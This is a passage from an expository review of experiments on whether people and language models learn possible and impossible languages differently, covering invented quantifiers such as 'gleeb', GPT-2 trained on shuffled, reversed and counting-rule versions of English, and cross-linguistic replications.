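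### Teaching people a new quantifier

Hunter and Lidz, in *Conservativity and learnability of determiners* (2013), tested whether children can learn a quantifier that isn't conservative. They taught 20 children aged four and five a made-up word, "gleeb". For half of the children, "gleeb girls are on the beach" meant that not all the girls were on the beach, which is conservative. For the others it meant that not only girls were on the beach, which isn't conservative because it depends on whether any boys were there.

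Each child met a puppet who liked some picture cards and disliked others. The experimenter explained that the puppet liked a card "because gleeb girls are on the beach", or disliked it because that wasn't true. After five cards, the child sorted five more. The children did well when "gleeb" meant "not all", but not significantly better than guessing when it meant "not only".

Spenader and de Villiers, in *Are conservative quantifiers easier to learn?* (2019), repeated the experiment with adults and children and found no advantage for conservative quantifiers. Some adults did very well with "not only" by noticing that the puppet liked cards with boys on the beach. They could sort the cards this way without giving "gleeb" any meaning, so the task may not measure word learning.

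Spenader and de Villiers then designed a task in which a puppet corrected false situations, for example by handing a treasure chest to a pirate who lacked one. Dutch children quickly learned a made-up word that meant "all" (98.5% correct) or "only" (96.6%). They already had Dutch words for both, so they could have treated the new word as a synonym. Most children failed to learn the word when it meant "not all" or "not only".

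Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, argue that the earlier experiments were too short and too small to give reliable answers. They gave each of 372 English-speaking adults 84 practice trials with feedback and then 12 test trials. The participants saw coloured shapes and judged sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red". Of those learning "not all", 43% got at least 10 of the 12 test trials right, compared with 4% of those learning "not only".

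These are the average scores from the experiments that compared the two meanings, where guessing would give 50%:

| Experiment | Learners | "Not all" (conservative) | "Not only" (not conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Lidz | 20 children | 82% | 62% |
| Spenader and de Villiers, same task | 20 children | 60% | 68% |
| Spenader and de Villiers, same task | 18 adults | 56% | 69% |
| Spenader and de Villiers, new task | 37 children | 63% | 54% |
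| Ramotowska and colleagues | 90 adults | 67% | 53% |

The largest experiment supports Hunter and Lidz. Knowlton and colleagues also found a clear difference, using a different pair of meanings. In their experiments, "gleeb of the circles are blue" meant either that all but one of the circles were blue, or that the circles outnumbered the blue things by one. If a picture contains three circles, two of them blue, and a blue square, the sentence is true on the first meaning, which is conservative, and false on the second, because there are three circles and three blue things.

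Adults learned the conservative meaning but scored at chance on the non-conservative one. This held even when Knowlton and colleagues told them the exact meaning, explained eight examples, and tested them five minutes later. The gap disappeared when "gleeb" was a verb, as in "The circles gleeb the blue shapes", so participants could understand the idea of outnumbering by one and had trouble only when a determiner expressed it.

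The experiments show that English-speaking adults resist non-conservative determiners, but this could be because they know English rather than because of an innate limit. "Not all of the squares are red" and "All but one of the circles are blue" are ordinary English, but "Not only of the squares are red" is not. An adult who tries English phrases in place of "gleeb" can therefore find the conservative meanings but never the non-conservative ones. The result for verbs fits this explanation too, because English has the verb "outnumber".

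### Conservativity in neural networks

An untrained neural network avoids this problem because it doesn't know English. Ramotowska and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to judge whether quantified statements were true. The networks learned "at least 3" faster than "the first 3", which depends on the order of the objects, not just their number. They also learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which isn't monotone.

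These results partly match those for people. About half of the adults who practised "at least 3" learned it, compared with about a quarter for "the first 3". But adults were equally accurate (67%) with "at most 2" and "between 3 and 6", even though only "at most 2" is monotone.

The networks showed no preference for conservative quantifiers. They learned "not all" as fast as "not only", and "most" as fast as an invented quantifier that meant "there are more As than Bs". Ramotowska and colleagues point out that the input format guaranteed this. Each object came with a label saying whether it was in both sets, only in A, only in B, or in neither. "Not all" is true if some object has the label "only in A", and "not only" is true if some object has the label "only in B". These two labels are interchangeable to an untrained network, so the two tasks are equally hard.

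Nothing in the networks' input showed that A came from the noun next to the quantifier. A language model gets that kind of information from the sentences it reads, so the 2019 result is weak evidence about whether language models would learn conservative determiners more easily.

It does fit an explanation of conservativity that has nothing to do with how hard a meaning is. Spenader and de Villiers describe a 2015 proposal by Romoli that grammar itself repeats the noun when it builds the meaning of a sentence. "Gleeb dogs bark" would then always mean "Gleeb dogs are dogs that bark". The effect on non-conservative determiners is drastic:

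- "Yreve dogs bark" would mean that all dogs that bark are dogs, which is always true.
- "Not only", used as a determiner, would mean that some dogs that bark aren't dogs, which is never true.
- "Equi dogs bark" would mean that there are as many dogs as dogs that bark, which is just "every dog barks".

On this account a language could contain such a word, but nobody could use it to express a non-conservative meaning. In Knowlton and colleagues' experiment, repeating the noun would turn "the circles outnumber the blue things by one" into "all but one of the circles are blue". The correct answers for the two groups were opposites, so the proposal predicts that someone who consistently heard the sentence this way would get every test question wrong. Participants scored at chance instead, but this isn't strong evidence against Romoli, because they had been told repeatedly during training that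 this reading was wrong.

### Words that languages happen not to have

A meaning can be missing from the world's languages without being hard to learn. Hunter, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *Restrictions on the meanings of determiners*, compared two meanings that no determiner has, a conservative version of "less than half" and a non-conservative counterpart. Children could grasp only the conservative one.

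English has "no" for "not some" and "nor" for "not or", but no single word for "not all" or "not both". Spenader and de Villiers say they know of no language with a one-word quantifier for "not all". The linguist Laurence Horn drew attention to this pattern in the 1970s and explained it by implicature. Since "some" usually suggests "not all" and "or" usually suggests "not both", speakers would seldom need separate words for these meanings.

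This explanation is incomplete because it works equally well in reverse. "Not all the students passed" usually suggests that some did, so languages could have had a word for "not all" and done without "some". Perhaps they don't because negative meanings are harder to learn, which is why Knowlton and colleagues avoided them. In the study by Ramotowska and colleagues, only 43% of adults had learned "not all" after 84 trials. Since some people did learn it, a word's absence from every known language is weak evidence that people can't learn it.

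### From the laboratory to infancy

Testing directly whether a child could acquire an impossible language would require raising a baby on one, which would be unethical. Every learner in these experiments already spoke at least one language, and even Hunter and Lidz's four-year-olds were old enough to know "all" and "only".

Adults who learn a counting rule may be using general reasoning that a baby lacks, so Musso's results don't refute the claim that a baby couldn't acquire the rule. Smith and colleagues thought that adults who meet a rule that Universal Grammar excludes can still form a hypothesis from the examples and apply it.

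Failures to learn are just as ambiguous, because adults may be guessing from the words and grammar they already know. Ramotowska and colleagues think adults learn a word like "gleeb" largely by searching through concepts they already have. Knowlton and colleagues argue that if adults can't learn a meaning with all their mental resources, it is hard to imagine children doing better. But they accept that adults may fail by overthinking a task that children would find easy.

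Age and prior knowledge matter less when comparing two rules taught to the same kind of learner in the same task. Such comparisons can show that people find one rule harder than another, and they suggest that people strongly resist non-conservative determiners. They can't show that no child could learn a given rule. For counting rules, the behavioural evidence is mixed even on difficulty, since Epun's learners never worked out the rule for "-nog" and Musso's learners mastered theirs.

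## Training GPT-2 on impossible versions of English

Researchers can train a network on an impossible language, which they can't ethically do with a child, and they control every sentence in its training data. Two such experiments, published in 2020 and 2024, led to opposite conclusions about whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones.

### The experiment behind the 2023 claim

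In the online version of their 2023 essay, Chomsky and colleagues linked their claim about impossible languages to an experiment that Mitchell and Bowers (2020) described in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Mitchell and Bowers trained copies of it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. For some copies they altered each sentence from a random point onward and put a marker (written here as #) where the change began:

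- **Reversed:** the remaining words came in reverse order, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" turned into "The man whose dog # apples likes barks".
- **Repeated:** a random word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed.
- **Swapped vocabulary:** a fixed random code replaced each remaining word with another, which gave "The man whose dog # and copy Simpson".

They then tested whether the network could choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The man whose dog # apples likes", it should score "barks" above "bark", because "dog" is singular. Guessing would be right half the time.

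| Training text | Correct verb form |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% |
| Reversed | 79.3% |
| Swapped vocabulary | 75.6% |
| Repeated | 73.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

These results only weakly support the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The network trained on repeated words scored six points below the one trained on ordinary English. With only a handful of training runs per language, a real difference of that size could easily fail a significance test. Mitchell and Bowers also measured a single skill after 40 passes through the text, so the scores don't show how quickly the networks learned. Since every altered sentence began as ordinary English, no network had to learn an impossible language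 from scratch.

Mitchell and Bowers also identified which of the network's parameters mattered for each choice of verb. They measured the overlap between two sentences on a scale where 1 means that the same parameters mattered in the same way and 0 means no overlap. Unrelated sentences scored about 0, which suggests that the network had no general mechanism for agreement. The ordinary and reversed versions of the same sentence scored about 0.7, though some of that overlap is unsurprising because both versions have the same subject and verb. In people, by contrast, brain scans by Musso and colleagues had suggested that real and unreal rules draw on different resources.

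### Twelve altered languages

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to match the amount of language an English-speaking child encounters. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and can directly access every earlier token in its context without having to compress them into a summary.

Kallini and colleagues wrote programs that turned this text into twelve altered languages in three families, called shuffle, reverse and hop. Each family also had a control language that was English or very close to it. For each of the 15 languages, they trained five models from different random starting values, 75 in all. Each model made 10 to 12 passes through its text.

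The programs rearranged tokens, not words. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." has nine tokens, including the full stop. Here is that sentence in the main languages:

| Family | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Control | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Shuffle | Random shuffle | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
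| Shuffle | Fixed shuffle | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Shuffle | Local shuffle, windows of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Shuffle | Even-odd shuffle | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reverse | Control | He cleans his very messy books R he lf . |
| Reverse | Partial reversal | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Reverse | Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
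| Hop | Control | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Hop | Token hop | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Hop | Word hop | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The random shuffle puts the tokens of each sentence in a new random order. The fixed shuffle uses one order for each sentence length, counted in tokens. Kallini and colleagues suggest that this may be even less feasible for humans than random order, because a speaker would need a separate arbitrary rule for every length. The local shuffle rearranges tokens only within windows of three, five or ten tokens. The even-odd shuffle puts every other token first, then the rest.

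In the reverse family, the symbol R marks a randomly chosen point. The control also contains R, because a randomly placed symbol is hard to predict and leaving it out of the control would make the reversed languages look harder than they are.

The hop languages come closest to rules that linguists have called impossible. The program strips the ending from every third-person present-tense verb and adds a marker, S for a singular subject or P for a plural one. In the control the marker stands right after the verb, like the English "-s". The other two languages rely on counting, as Musso's unreal Italian did, and the marker comes exactly four tokens later in one and exactly four words later in the other.

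### How well GPT-2 learned them

Kallini and colleagues first measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences of its own language, at many points during training. From about 500 training steps onward, the languages were clearly separated:

- The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles.
- The local shuffles came next, and smaller windows gave lower perplexity.
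- The three-token local shuffle and the even-odd shuffle were closest to English, but English stayed lowest throughout.
- The two reversed languages were much closer to their control, and partial reversal was slightly easier than full reversal.
- The hop languages barely differed from their control, though the control was again the easiest.

Some of these gaps are better evidence about GPT-2 than others. Even a perfect predictor would do worse on the random shuffle than on English. Nine different tokens can be arranged in 362,880 orders, and if all the orders are equally likely, the order alone adds about 18 bits of surprisal to the sentence, or two bits per token. In ordinary English the words largely determine the order, so shuffling a sentence of this length could raise perplexity as much as fourfold even if the model had learned everything it could.

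The other languages don't have this problem, because someone who knew the rule could turn every sentence back into English. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* that reversibly rearranging sentences without changing their length doesn't change how unpredictable the language is overall. A perfect predictor would therefore get the same score on the fixed shuffles as on English, so GPT-2's much worse score on the shuffles reflects how it learns. GPT-2 did learn something about the shuffles, since a model trained on one of them predicted it better than the others.

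Kallini and colleagues repeated the experiments with a version of GPT-2 that received no direct information about the position of each token, and the main findings were the same.

### The verb markers

Since perplexity can hide what happens at a few tokens, Kallini and colleagues also looked at the verb markers themselves, using two tests.

One measure was the average surprisal of the marker where the rule required it. This surprisal was lowest in the control language at every stage of training, so GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it stood next to the verb.

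The other test compared the model's surprisal at the marker with its surprisal at the next word when the marker was missing. In the control language, "He clean" should be followed by S. If a model gives S a probability of 1/2 and "his" a probability of 1/64, their surprisals are 1 and 6 bits. A larger difference, here 5 bits, means the model predicts the marker more strongly. This difference was also largest for the control language.

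GPT-2 learned the counting rules, but less well. It did better at counting tokens than at counting words, which makes sense since it reads tokens. Kallini and colleagues point out that people probably don't use tokens as basic units, so this difference has no obvious human counterpart.

A third experiment examined how the models chose between S and P. It used a form of activation patching, the method that Yoon and colleagues later applied to negation, with two prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. If patching an activation from the plural prompt into the singular one made the model favour P over S, the patched location held information about the subject's number.

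In all three hop models, the information was at the subject up to about the third of GPT-2's twelve layers, then at the last token before the marker, where the model predicts the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the other two. Kallini and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 develops natural solutions to unnatural rules.

This experiment traced which marker the model chose, but not how it determined the marker's position. The results would look the same even if the model counted four words by a quite unnatural mechanism. The shared mechanism resembles what Mitchell and Bowers found in their LSTM, where ordinary and reversed sentences relied on many of the same parameters. They took the sharing as a sign that the network was unlike people, while Kallini and colleagues present it as a sign that GPT-2 handles odd rules in a sensible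 way. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how people process such rules, and the main evidence on that is Musso's scans.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns English more easily than the altered versions because of information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to appear close together. In English, an adjective is usually near its noun, and a verb near its object. Shuffling a whole sentence scatters these words, while shuffling within windows of three tokens moves them only slightly.

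An invented language shows why this matters. Each sentence has two pairs of words, and each pair is "salt pepper" or "knife fork" with equal probability, as in "salt pepper knife fork". A reader who remembers the whole sentence has to guess only at the start of each pair, for a total of 2 bits of surprisal. If the first words of both pairs instead came before their partners, as in "salt knife pepper fork", the total for this reader would still be 2 bits, because the first two words determine the third and fourth. But a reader who remembers only the previous word would face an even choice at all four positions, for a total of 4 bits.

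Someya and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called m-local entropy:

m-local entropy = average uncertainty about the next symbol, given only the m − 1 symbols before it

In one study, researchers rearranged English in reversible ways that left its overall unpredictability unchanged but altered its m-local entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next symbol from the m−1 symbols before it. Both LSTMs and transformers learned the languages less well as m-local entropy rose. The same pattern appeared in artificial languages generated from simple random processes, so it doesn't depend on English or on how it is scrambled.

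Locality also explains why GPT-2 learned some of Kallini's impossible languages better than others. Full reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, and GPT-2 learned it nearly as well as English. The fixed shuffles separate most neighbouring words, and GPT-2 learned them badly. But locality is an imperfect guide to what people can learn, because full reversal is also supposed to be impossible. Kallini and colleagues point out that reversal would disrupt the links between pronouns and the nouns they refer to.

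People and models may also prefer locality for different reasons. Researchers usually trace the human preference to limited memory. GPT-2 can look back over 1,024 tokens, and Kallini and colleagues attribute its preference to its training to predict the next token. Kallini and Potts later proposed in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) that reducing a model's memory might make it favour locality more strongly and so match human languages better.

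Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, took models that Kallini's team had trained on altered English and trained them further to turn it back into ordinary English. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how many grammatical links between words it shared with the original. On short sentences from conversations, the models scored 0.67 for partial reversal, 0.53 for local shuffling and 0.51 for full shuffling. On long sentences from books, the scores for partial reversal and local shuffling rose, while the score for full shuffling fell sharply.

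Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that recovery gets harder as locality decreases, but their results on short sentences only partly support this. The scrambled inputs scored 0.48, 0.36 and 0.18 before the models tried to restore them, so the ranking partly reflects how much of the grammar survived the scrambling. The models also perfectly restored about 23% of the fully shuffled short sentences, compared with 17% of the locally shuffled ones.

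### Counting or distance?

The counting rule in the hop experiment also moves the marker away from its verb, which makes the relation between them less local. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that the experiment therefore doesn't test what linguists have claimed about people.

He explains the claim with a standard example. "The dog will bark" becomes the question "Will the dog bark?", which might suggest a rule of moving the third word to the front. But that rule turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" English speakers instead move the sixth word in that sentence, and the eighth in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark". Moving the last "will" doesn't always work either, since "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark" needs its first "will" at the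 front.

No rule based on counting words picks out the right "will" every time. The correct rule refers to phrases, or constituents. It moves the main clause's "will", which follows the whole subject, however long the subject is. Hunter writes that natural languages are full of such rules, which link words that may be far apart, and that no known language links distant words by counting. The claim is that people can naturally handle distant links based on phrases but not those based on counting.

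Word hop places the verb's marker at a distance from the verb set by counting, while the control always places it next to the verb. GPT-2's trouble with word hop might therefore come from counting or merely from distance. English also has phrase-based rules for verb endings. In "The gift from the men wins", for example, the verb agrees with "gift" and not with the nearer noun, "men". But these rules apply equally in both languages, so they can't explain a difference between the two.

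Hunter proposes two fairer comparisons. One keeps word hop and sets it against a language in which the marker comes at the end of the verb's object:

| English | Phrase rule | Counting rule (word hop) |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans it with a big red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom | He clean it with a big S red broom |
| He cleans the bookshelf with glee | He clean the bookshelf S with glee | He clean the bookshelf with glee S |
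| He cleans the bookshelf that is messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S | He clean the bookshelf that is S messy |

The other keeps the control language, in which the marker follows the verb, and sets it against a language in which the marker comes four words after the subject:

| English | Phrase rule (the hop control) | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| He always cleans his messy bookshelf | He always clean S his messy bookshelf | He always clean his messy S bookshelf |
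| He without doubt cleans it | He without doubt clean S it | He without doubt clean it S |

Hunter acknowledges problems with both comparisons. In the first, linguists disagree about what counts as the verb's object in phrases such as "look up the number". In the second, the marker always follows a verb under the phrase rule but can follow almost any kind of word under the counting rule, so the phrase rule may be easier to learn just because it is more regular.

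The first comparison also needs to control for distance. In the three sentences above, the phrase rule puts the marker one, two and five words after the verb, while the counting rule always puts it four words after. Objects are often short, so a model that learns short-distance dependencies more easily could do better on the phrase rule even if it isn't sensitive to phrases. An experimenter could control for this by comparing the rules only where the distances match.

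Hunter asks whether a counting rule is harder for GPT-2 than a phrase-based rule over the same distance. He doesn't predict the outcome, and he doesn't require GPT-2 to fail completely at counting, since people can sometimes learn counting rules too.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* restates Hunter's objection and describes the issue as unsettled. Kallini and Potts mention his pairs of languages as new candidates for testing and ask what kind of language model would show the difference. No one appears to have published an experiment that makes either comparison.

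*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) tests another counting rule. One of its altered versions of English puts "not" at the start of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of a sentence with an odd number. The study reports that GPT-2 small favoured languages with hierarchical structure. But to separate the effect of counting from that of distance, the odd-even rule would also need to be compared with a phrase-based rule that places "not" at an equal distance.

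### How much harder is "harder"?

Bowers and Mitchell, who ran the 2020 experiment, think Kallini's results support Chomsky. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they argue that only two kinds of altered English gave GPT-2 much trouble. The random shuffle had no word order to learn. The fixed shuffle had a different random order for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many orders, which would be hard for any learner. GPT-2 learned several of the other altered versions almost as easily as English, including partial reversal, which was based on a language from their 2020 experiment.

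They also draw on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. On this view, GPT-2's failures on some languages are unsurprising, and its successes matter more, because a model that easily learns languages people can't learn is not an adequate model of how people learn.

Futrell and Mahowald, who were on Kallini's team, reply that this misdescribes the study, because every altered language was harder than English. They add that Kallini's team did attribute the gap to biases that fit the structure of language, though these may also be useful for other tasks.

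The differences went in the direction Futrell and Mahowald describe, though many were small, as Bowers and Mitchell point out. Bowers and Mitchell's explanation doesn't cover the local shuffles. These follow a fixed pattern within each window, yet GPT-2's perplexity still rose as the windows grew from three tokens to ten. Information locality explains both this result and the results for the fixed shuffles.

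The small gaps for the hop languages matter more to Chomsky's argument. GPT-2 did not learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", but it learned word hop with only a modest disadvantage, and Chomsky's theory implies that no child could acquire word hop as a native language. If children have such a limit, GPT-2 doesn't share it. Some later experiments, including those by Ziv and colleagues on a wider set of languages and by Jia and colleagues on larger models, have found even smaller differences.

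Perplexity may understate the difference, though. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on altered English. The models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones declined only gradually as information locality fell, but they produced far fewer good long sentences than models usually do. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that such languages may not exist because speakers couldn't produce them well enough to pass them on. In the usual linguistic explanation, as Hunter describes it, no child would ever develop a language based on counting in the first place.

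## Repeating the training experiments in other languages and with larger models

The experiments with GPT-2 used only English and one small model. Researchers have since repeated them in more than a dozen other languages and with models over a hundred times larger. Their results conflict, partly because they altered the languages and trained the models in different ways.

### Twelve languages and nine languages

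In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on twelve languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, and on nine altered versions of each. Seven of the alterations were shuffles that Kallini and colleagues had used on English. Of the other two, one swapped each pair of neighbouring tokens and the other reversed the whole sentence. Yang and colleagues left out the counting rules. All nine alterations are reversible.

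They used about a million sentences that exist in translation in all twelve languages, mostly from film subtitles, talks and web pages. The English version has about 10 million words.

In eleven of the twelve languages, the original version had a lower average perplexity than all nine altered versions at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was not significant. The gaps were clearest early in training, and in French, Italian and Portuguese some were no longer significant later.

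Ziv and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, with six alterations of each language. That makes 54 comparisons between a language and an altered version of it. For each one, they averaged the difference between the two learning curves:

mean error = average over training of (perplexity on the original − perplexity on the altered version)

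The mean error is negative when the original is easier. It was negative in 28 of the 54 comparisons, and coin tosses would average 27. Coin tosses would land at least this far from 27 about 89% of the time (p = 0.892). In most cases the two curves almost coincided.

The total hides large differences between the alterations:

| Alteration | Comparisons in which the original was easier |
|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 |
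| Reverse the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swap the first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
| Fixed shuffle, partial reversal and a marker three tokens after the verb, together | 16 of 27 |

If the direction were random, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. That is weak evidence, because with six alterations, one could easily stand out by luck. But it shows the weakness of a single test over all 54 comparisons, which gives every comparison the same weight. Swapping the first and third tokens leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so it should barely affect a score averaged over every token, yet it counts as much as shuffling the whole sentence. A tiny difference in scores also counts as much as a huge one.

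Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained only one model per text. Their nine languages, each with six altered and three control versions, make 81 texts, and they report about 81 hours of computing at about an hour per experiment. When two curves nearly coincide, the random starting values of a single run could determine which is lower.

### Comparing one language with another

Both teams also asked whether perplexity separates all real languages from all altered ones. In the twelve-language experiment, it did so only partly. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English with its tokens shuffled in windows of three. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real languages from altered ones by perplexity. It scored 0.75 on a measure that averages its success on the two groups, where 1 would be perfect. With nine altered versions for every real language,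 a classifier that always answered "altered" would score about 0.47.

Ziv and colleagues compared variation between languages with variation between versions of a single language. They reasoned that if GPT-2 separated possible from impossible languages, the real languages would cluster together and the altered versions would lie far from their originals. They found the opposite. Every version of Russian and Italian was harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages.

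These comparisons provide little evidence about possible and impossible languages, because perplexity also depends on a language's vocabulary. A language whose nouns and verbs take many endings has more distinct words, and each one is harder to predict. Suppose English has a perplexity of 50 and shuffled English 60, while Russian has 200 and shuffled Russian 240. The shuffle raises perplexity by 20% in both languages, yet the two versions of Russian are much closer to each other than to either version of English. The differences between languages would obscure the effect of the shuffle, even though that effect was consistent.

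Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, found direct evidence for the role of vocabulary. They trained small models on ten European languages and tried to predict each language's surprisal from simple statistics, such as sentence length, word length and the share of the text made up by the 100 most common words. When they fitted the prediction for each language using only the other nine, it explained 97% of the variation overall. Whether linguists class a language as having free or fixed word order was much less useful for predicting surprisal.

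Comparing a language with altered versions of itself avoids most of this problem, because the vocabulary stays the same. The two teams disagree about this comparison.

### Why the results conflict

Ziv and colleagues list several differences between their experiment and the earlier ones, including the tokeniser and warm-up. A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens. Warm-up means starting training with very small adjustments to the parameters and making them larger over the first steps, which helps keep early training stable.

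| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | about 100 million words of English | translated sentences, about 10 million words in English | about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language |
| Tokeniser | ready-made, splits some words into pieces | ready-made for each language, splits some words into pieces | splits at spaces, with a vocabulary of 50,257 for each language |
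| Warm-up | yes | 120 of 1,200 steps | none |
| Models per text | 5 | 3 | apparently 1 |

The amount of text is unlikely to be the cause. When Yang and colleagues repeated the English experiment with a tenth of the original text, the altered languages ranked in the same order of difficulty. Warm-up alone is also a doubtful explanation. According to Yang and colleagues, Kallini's team had already tried other warm-up schedules without changing the ranking, though that is not the same as having no warm-up.

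The tokeniser probably matters more. If a tokeniser splits "bookshelf" into three pieces, shuffling tokens breaks up the word as well as the sentence. A model trained on whole words doesn't have this problem. Mayer Martins and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the same texts by whole words and by tokens. Shuffling tokens raised surprisal more, especially in languages such as Finnish and Czech, where words tend to have more tokens. Some of the difficulty in the earlier experiments therefore came from breaking up words by shuffling their tokens.

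But broken words can't account for all of it, because shuffling whole words also made every one of the ten languages harder. Mayer Martins and colleagues controlled the amount of disorder with a single number, θ:

probability of a word order ∝ e^(−θd)

Here d is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original order. A large positive θ leaves the sentence almost unchanged, θ = 0 makes every order equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence. The team drew one order for each sentence length, as in Kallini's fixed shuffles. Surprisal peaked near θ = 0 in all ten languages. Ziv and colleagues had also tested four of them (Danish, English, Finnish and French).

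Ziv and colleagues accept that their choices could have affected the results. They argue, however, that if learning curves really show which languages are natural for a model, the pattern should hold under any reasonable training set-up.

The result for fixed shuffles mostly meets that reasonable demand. Three teams, using different texts and tokenisers and two kinds of model, found that shuffling whole sentences makes a language harder for a small transformer to learn. Only Ziv and colleagues found no consistent effect. One possible reason is that their models learned little about word order in any language. A model that had learned only word frequencies would score a sentence the same in any order, so its learning curves for the original and shuffled languages would coincide. Comparing their models' perplexities with those of a pure word-frequency model would test this.

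The smaller gaps are much less robust. Jia and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on reversed English and got a perplexity of 5.07, against 5.00 for ordinary English. When they changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, the perplexity for reversed English fell to 4.81. A change of procedure can therefore move a score by more than the gap between the two languages. They didn't report a score for ordinary English with the new optimiser, so the result isn't evidence that reversed English is easier.

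### Implausible word orders and the speed of learning

Shuffled languages are far from anything people speak. Xu and colleagues tested implausible languages, which break strong tendencies among human languages but not universals. They started from English, where verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, and from Japanese, where both orders are reversed. In each altered version, they changed only one of five word orders. For example, one version of English puts the object before the verb but keeps prepositions before their nouns.

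They trained GPT-2 small and a relative of BERT, which fills in missing words, on 100 million words of Wikipedia in each version. By the end of training, the altered versions were about as predictable as the originals. Only one of the ten comparisons, English with its verbs and objects swapped, showed a significant gap in final perplexity.

Other measures showed a larger difference. When Xu and colleagues compared the scores throughout training, real English was significantly easier than all five altered versions, but real Japanese was not easier than its altered versions. They also gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the altered word order, and checked whether it gave the higher probability to the order it had trained on. Every model did so far more often than chance, but the models trained on the real languages did so more reliably in all ten comparisons.

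The statistics make that last result look stronger than it is. Each comparison used 72 scores, from two kinds of model, three random starts and twelve points in training. Scores from successive points in the same run are closely related, so the 72 scores are not independent.

Xu and colleagues also warn that their altered texts contain errors. The program that swapped phrases often misjudged where they began or ended. In "he was active in the rsp student wing", for example, it moved "was" by only one word instead of to the end. For English verbs and objects, about a quarter of its swaps were wrong. Learning may have been slower because the altered languages were less consistent, rather than because their word orders were less natural. However, Xu and colleagues note that most of the final perplexities were nearly equal, which they take as a sign that the altered texts were about as predictable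 as the originals. But the versions with swapped verbs and objects, which their human checkers rated as the least accurate, also had the highest perplexities.

Yang and colleagues ran into the opposite problem when they rearranged noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. Some of their orders occur in many languages, while others, such as "books three the interesting", occur in none. All the rearranged versions had lower perplexities than the originals, even those with orders that no language has. Real languages allow exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days" beside "five beautiful days", and putting every noun phrase in the same order removed them. The altered languages were therefore more regular, so even a perfect predictor would have scored better on them.

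They therefore also used pairs of sentences, with a score that subtracts one share from another:

score = share of pairs in which the model trained on the real language favours the real order − share in which the model trained on the altered language favours the altered order

This score was positive in all four languages for the two orders that no language has, meaning that the models learned the real order more reliably. But in English and Chinese, it was also positive for the version that imposed the language's usual order everywhere. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the program's intervention rather than from whether the order is natural.

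Xu's pattern, in which models learn more slowly but end up performing nearly as well, also appears in a cleaner experiment that uses no real language. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built languages from six symbols. They generated several independent sequences and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each in turn. With five sequences, the four preceding symbols give no information about the next one, so a model has to use the symbol five places back. The control languages contained the same sequences one after another.

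GPT-2 small came within 1% of the best possible score on all of these languages, but it needed more training when it had to look further back. Whether distant links appear harder for it therefore depends on when the experimenter stops training. A model from the same family as BERT learned the woven languages as easily as the controls. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from predicting text from left to right, which people also have to do when they listen.

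These languages are far simpler than English, which has many words and links of many lengths, so a model trained on real text may never reach the best possible score. Differences in stopping time don't explain why Ziv's results conflict with the earlier ones, because Ziv and colleagues averaged over all of training and would have detected a difference in learning speed.

### Reading backwards

Reversal is the alteration on which the studies differ most. The differences are usually small, as one would expect when neighbouring words stay together.

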